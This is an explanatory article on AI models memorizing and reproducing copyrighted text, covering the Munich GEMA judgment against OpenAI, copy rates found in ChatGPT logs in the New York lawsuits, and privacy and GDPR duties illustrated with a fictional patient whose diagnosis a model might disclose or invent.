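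Statutes and old poems present no copyright problem, so stopping a model from reciting them makes it less accurate with no legal benefit. For example, after training with ParaPO, a method that favours paraphrases, Llama lost the ability to recite some famous quotations, many of which were presumably old enough to quote freely.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in its brief against the novelists that nothing in pretraining separates common idioms and public-domain texts from popular passages of copyrighted books. The developer therefore has to supply this legal distinction, for example with a list of protected texts.

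Recent song lyrics are the hardest case because they are short and protected by copyright, and people usually want the full text. If a model reproduces them accurately and in full without a licence, the output probably infringes copyright. Changing a few words misquotes the song and may still infringe.

### Memorized and altered lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht". ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

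The court found that OpenAI had copied the lyrics twice, once in the model's weights and again in ChatGPT's answers. The lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by coincidence, so the court concluded that the model had memorized them. This counted as copying even though the weights hold only numbers from which the model computes probabilities. European law allows developers to copy texts to analyse them, but the court held that memorizing whole lyrics goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users who typed the requests.

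Some of ChatGPT's answers altered the lyrics, but the court still found copyright infringement because the original elements of the songs were recognizable throughout. It dismissed GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. An altered lyric can therefore be both a hallucination and an infringing copy, though OpenAI was liable here only for the copying.

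If a text memorized in a model's weights is itself a copy, as the Munich court found, a developer can't cure the infringement with a filter or a refusal, because both leave the text in the model. The developer would have to prevent memorization or remove the text afterwards. In its New York brief, by contrast, OpenAI says that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data" during pretraining, though it accepts that models can memorize passages they are trained on hundreds of times. The Munich judgment was still open to appeal when the court announced it.

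### How often ChatGPT copied in real conversations

The New York cases have produced rare evidence of how often ordinary users receive copied text. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the plaintiffs' works, and the plaintiffs' experts ran their own searches. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's two briefs.

| Who searched | Works | Copies found | Share of conversations |
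|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All the news plaintiffs' articles | 24 in 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Experts for The Times and the Daily News group | News articles | – | 0.00011% |
| Expert for Ziff Davis | News articles | – | 0.00002% |
| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | – | 0.000008% |
| Expert for The Intercept | News articles | – | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI's expert | The novelists' books | 14 in 20 million | 0.00007% |
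| The novelists' side | The novelists' books | 31 in 108 million | 0.00003% |

Most of the copies were short. The longest that OpenAI reports from news articles were 29 and 43 words long. Of the 14 copies from books, 12 had at most 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122.

These numbers are much lower than the plaintiffs had expected. In November 2025, before the plaintiffs received the logs, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) put their estimate at 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. Both sides later counted so few cases that copying must have been rare in the conversations they searched.

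But the rates don't show how much text the models had memorized. Most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with news or novels, so a better test would count copies only among requests about the works at issue. OpenAI had also deduplicated its training data, trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filtered their output, so the rates reflect these safeguards as well as what the models had memorized. They also cover only older models, none later than GPT-4o mini. Even a rate of one in about 830,000 would produce about 12,000 copies in ten billion conversations.

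The scoring may also matter. OpenAI reports only verbatim copies of news articles, but its count for books includes near-copies. Including near-copies in the search of the news logs might have turned up more.

### The dispute over the sample

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations at all. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) say they first asked for 120 million and accepted fewer partly because OpenAI said it could not search its logs. They say later testimony showed that OpenAI had already searched such logs for their articles.

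The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after The Times sued, including some that a judge had already ordered it to keep. OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations selected for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. OpenAI used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions in the first version of the sample it handed over, which the judge called unusable. It supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

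The replaced conversations alone are unlikely to explain the low count. They make up about 9% of the sample, so to raise the total from 24 copies to 240, they would have needed to contain copies at about 100 times the rate found in the sample. The deleted conversations outside the sample are a more serious gap. Some came from users who had deleted a chat or chosen not to save it. People trying to get around a newspaper's paywall may be more likely to do that, but nobody can now check. The publishers want the court to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, which is far more than the surviving evidence can establish.

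### What deliberate testing extracted

Experts on both sides also tried to make the models regurgitate, and obtained more text than appeared in the logs. OpenAI's expert extracted an average of 2.3% of 19 articles. According to OpenAI, experts for three of the news groups extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of those groups' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each affected article. The longest passage the novelists' expert obtained was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book.

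OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that plaintiffs' experts extracted in an earlier case against Google Books, which Google won. But even a small percentage can cover many articles. The news plaintiffs are suing over about 10.8 million articles between them, so if 2.6% are partly extractable, that is more than a quarter of a million. Other researchers have extracted most of some books from commercial models, so the results in these cases are not an upper limit on what models in general have memorized.

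### Articles The Times never published

The Times complained of hallucination as well as copying. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Takes on OpenAI, Microsoft* (2024) describes an example in which Microsoft's Bing Chat invented a paragraph of a Times article, including quotations from Steve Forbes's daughter Moira that appear nowhere in the article. In another example, when asked for an essay on orange juice and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, an OpenAI model cited a Times article that did not exist, according to an OpenAI filing reproduced in HackerNoon's *Because it cannot sue ChatGPT for mimicry*.

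Copyright law was little help with these fabrications, since The Times had not written the text. *Journalistic Implications of AI* explains that the newspapers relied on trademark dilution instead, arguing that the false attributions damaged the reputation of their names. They later dropped the claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that Stein dismissed it with prejudice in August 2026, so they can't bring it again. The court therefore never decided whether the fabrications had harmed The Times.

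Encyclopaedia Britannica is still pursuing a separate lawsuit that combines copyright claims with a claim that an AI product falsely attributes invented content to Britannica, according to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*. A false-attribution claim could succeed even if a court found the training lawful.

### Where the New York cases stand

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the news publishers and the novelists all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The novelists want the court to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating their books and training on them, according to the Authors Guild. The news publishers have since urged Judge Stein not to find fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. In their own motion, the publishers do not yet ask for a ruling on OpenAI's outputs, because they are waiting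 for a decision on sanctions.

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had not ruled by November 11, five days after he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Any trial would take place in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

Two of the outside briefs would make the wording of a model's answers more important. The US government supports OpenAI on training but wants courts to judge training separately from what a model shows the public, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against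 New York Times*). On either view, a developer could train on an article and would risk liability only if the model reproduced too much of its text. The Munich court's reasoning is stricter, because it treats memorization itself as copying.

### Why a paraphrase does not protect a patient

Suppose a clinic's letter about Jonas Feld, a fictional schoolteacher, leaks onto the web and ends up in a model's training data. According to the letter, he has been treated for epilepsy since 2019. Someone then asks the model what illness he has.

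| Answer | Discloses his diagnosis? | False? |
|---|---|---|
| He has epilepsy. | Yes | No |
| He is an alcoholic. | No | Yes |
| I can't discuss a private person's health. | No | No |

The first answer copies no sentence from the letter but reveals Feld's diagnosis, so a filter for copied passages would not protect his privacy. Differential privacy can keep a model from learning a diagnosis that appears in only one record, but the model may then guess one, as in the second answer.

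Feld could lose his job because of the second answer, and he might be able to sue for defamation, though he might not win. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it.

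Only the refusal protects Feld from both harms, provided the model gives the same refusal for everyone. If its reply is "I have no information" for most people but "I can't discuss that" for Feld, an employer can guess that the model contains information about Feld.

### Accuracy and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both harms. Article 5 requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when an organization has processed it unlawfully. Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies.

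For Feld, these duties can conflict. If the developer improves the model's recall to make statements about people more accurate, the model may disclose his epilepsy more reliably. If the developer removes the diagnosis without training the model to refuse, the model may invent an illness, which breaches the accuracy duty. The balance is different for public figures. The right to erasure doesn't apply where the public's freedom of information overrides it, so a politician can't use it to remove every true but embarrassing fact.

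The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the accuracy duty with two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person, which would have left ChatGPT with hardly any answers about them.

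The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual with no criminal record. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, while correctly giving his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began to search the web for information about people and stopped repeating the story. But noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete it.

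### What regulators have decided

Italy's data protection authority acted first, temporarily blocking ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because the chatbot gave inaccurate information about people. As a condition for lifting the ban, it told OpenAI to let people have false statements about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI offered erasure and said it could not yet make corrections. The regulator let ChatGPT return, so in practice it accepted erasure in place of correction.

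In December 2024, the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The authority referred any continuing breaches to the Irish regulator, which had become OpenAI's lead supervisor in the EU.

In May 2024, European regulators' joint task force on ChatGPT took the preliminary, non-binding view that warning users about possible errors helps with transparency but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The task force gave warnings much less weight than the Georgia court did.

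Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, a system that reliably refused to reveal Feld's diagnosis would largely solve his problem. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if that data is very unlikely to be extractable, and that regulators must assess this case by case. If Feld's diagnosis is extractable, he may therefore be able to demand its removal from the model itself. The developer would then have to edit or retrain the model, and make sure that it didn't start producing a false diagnosis for him instead.
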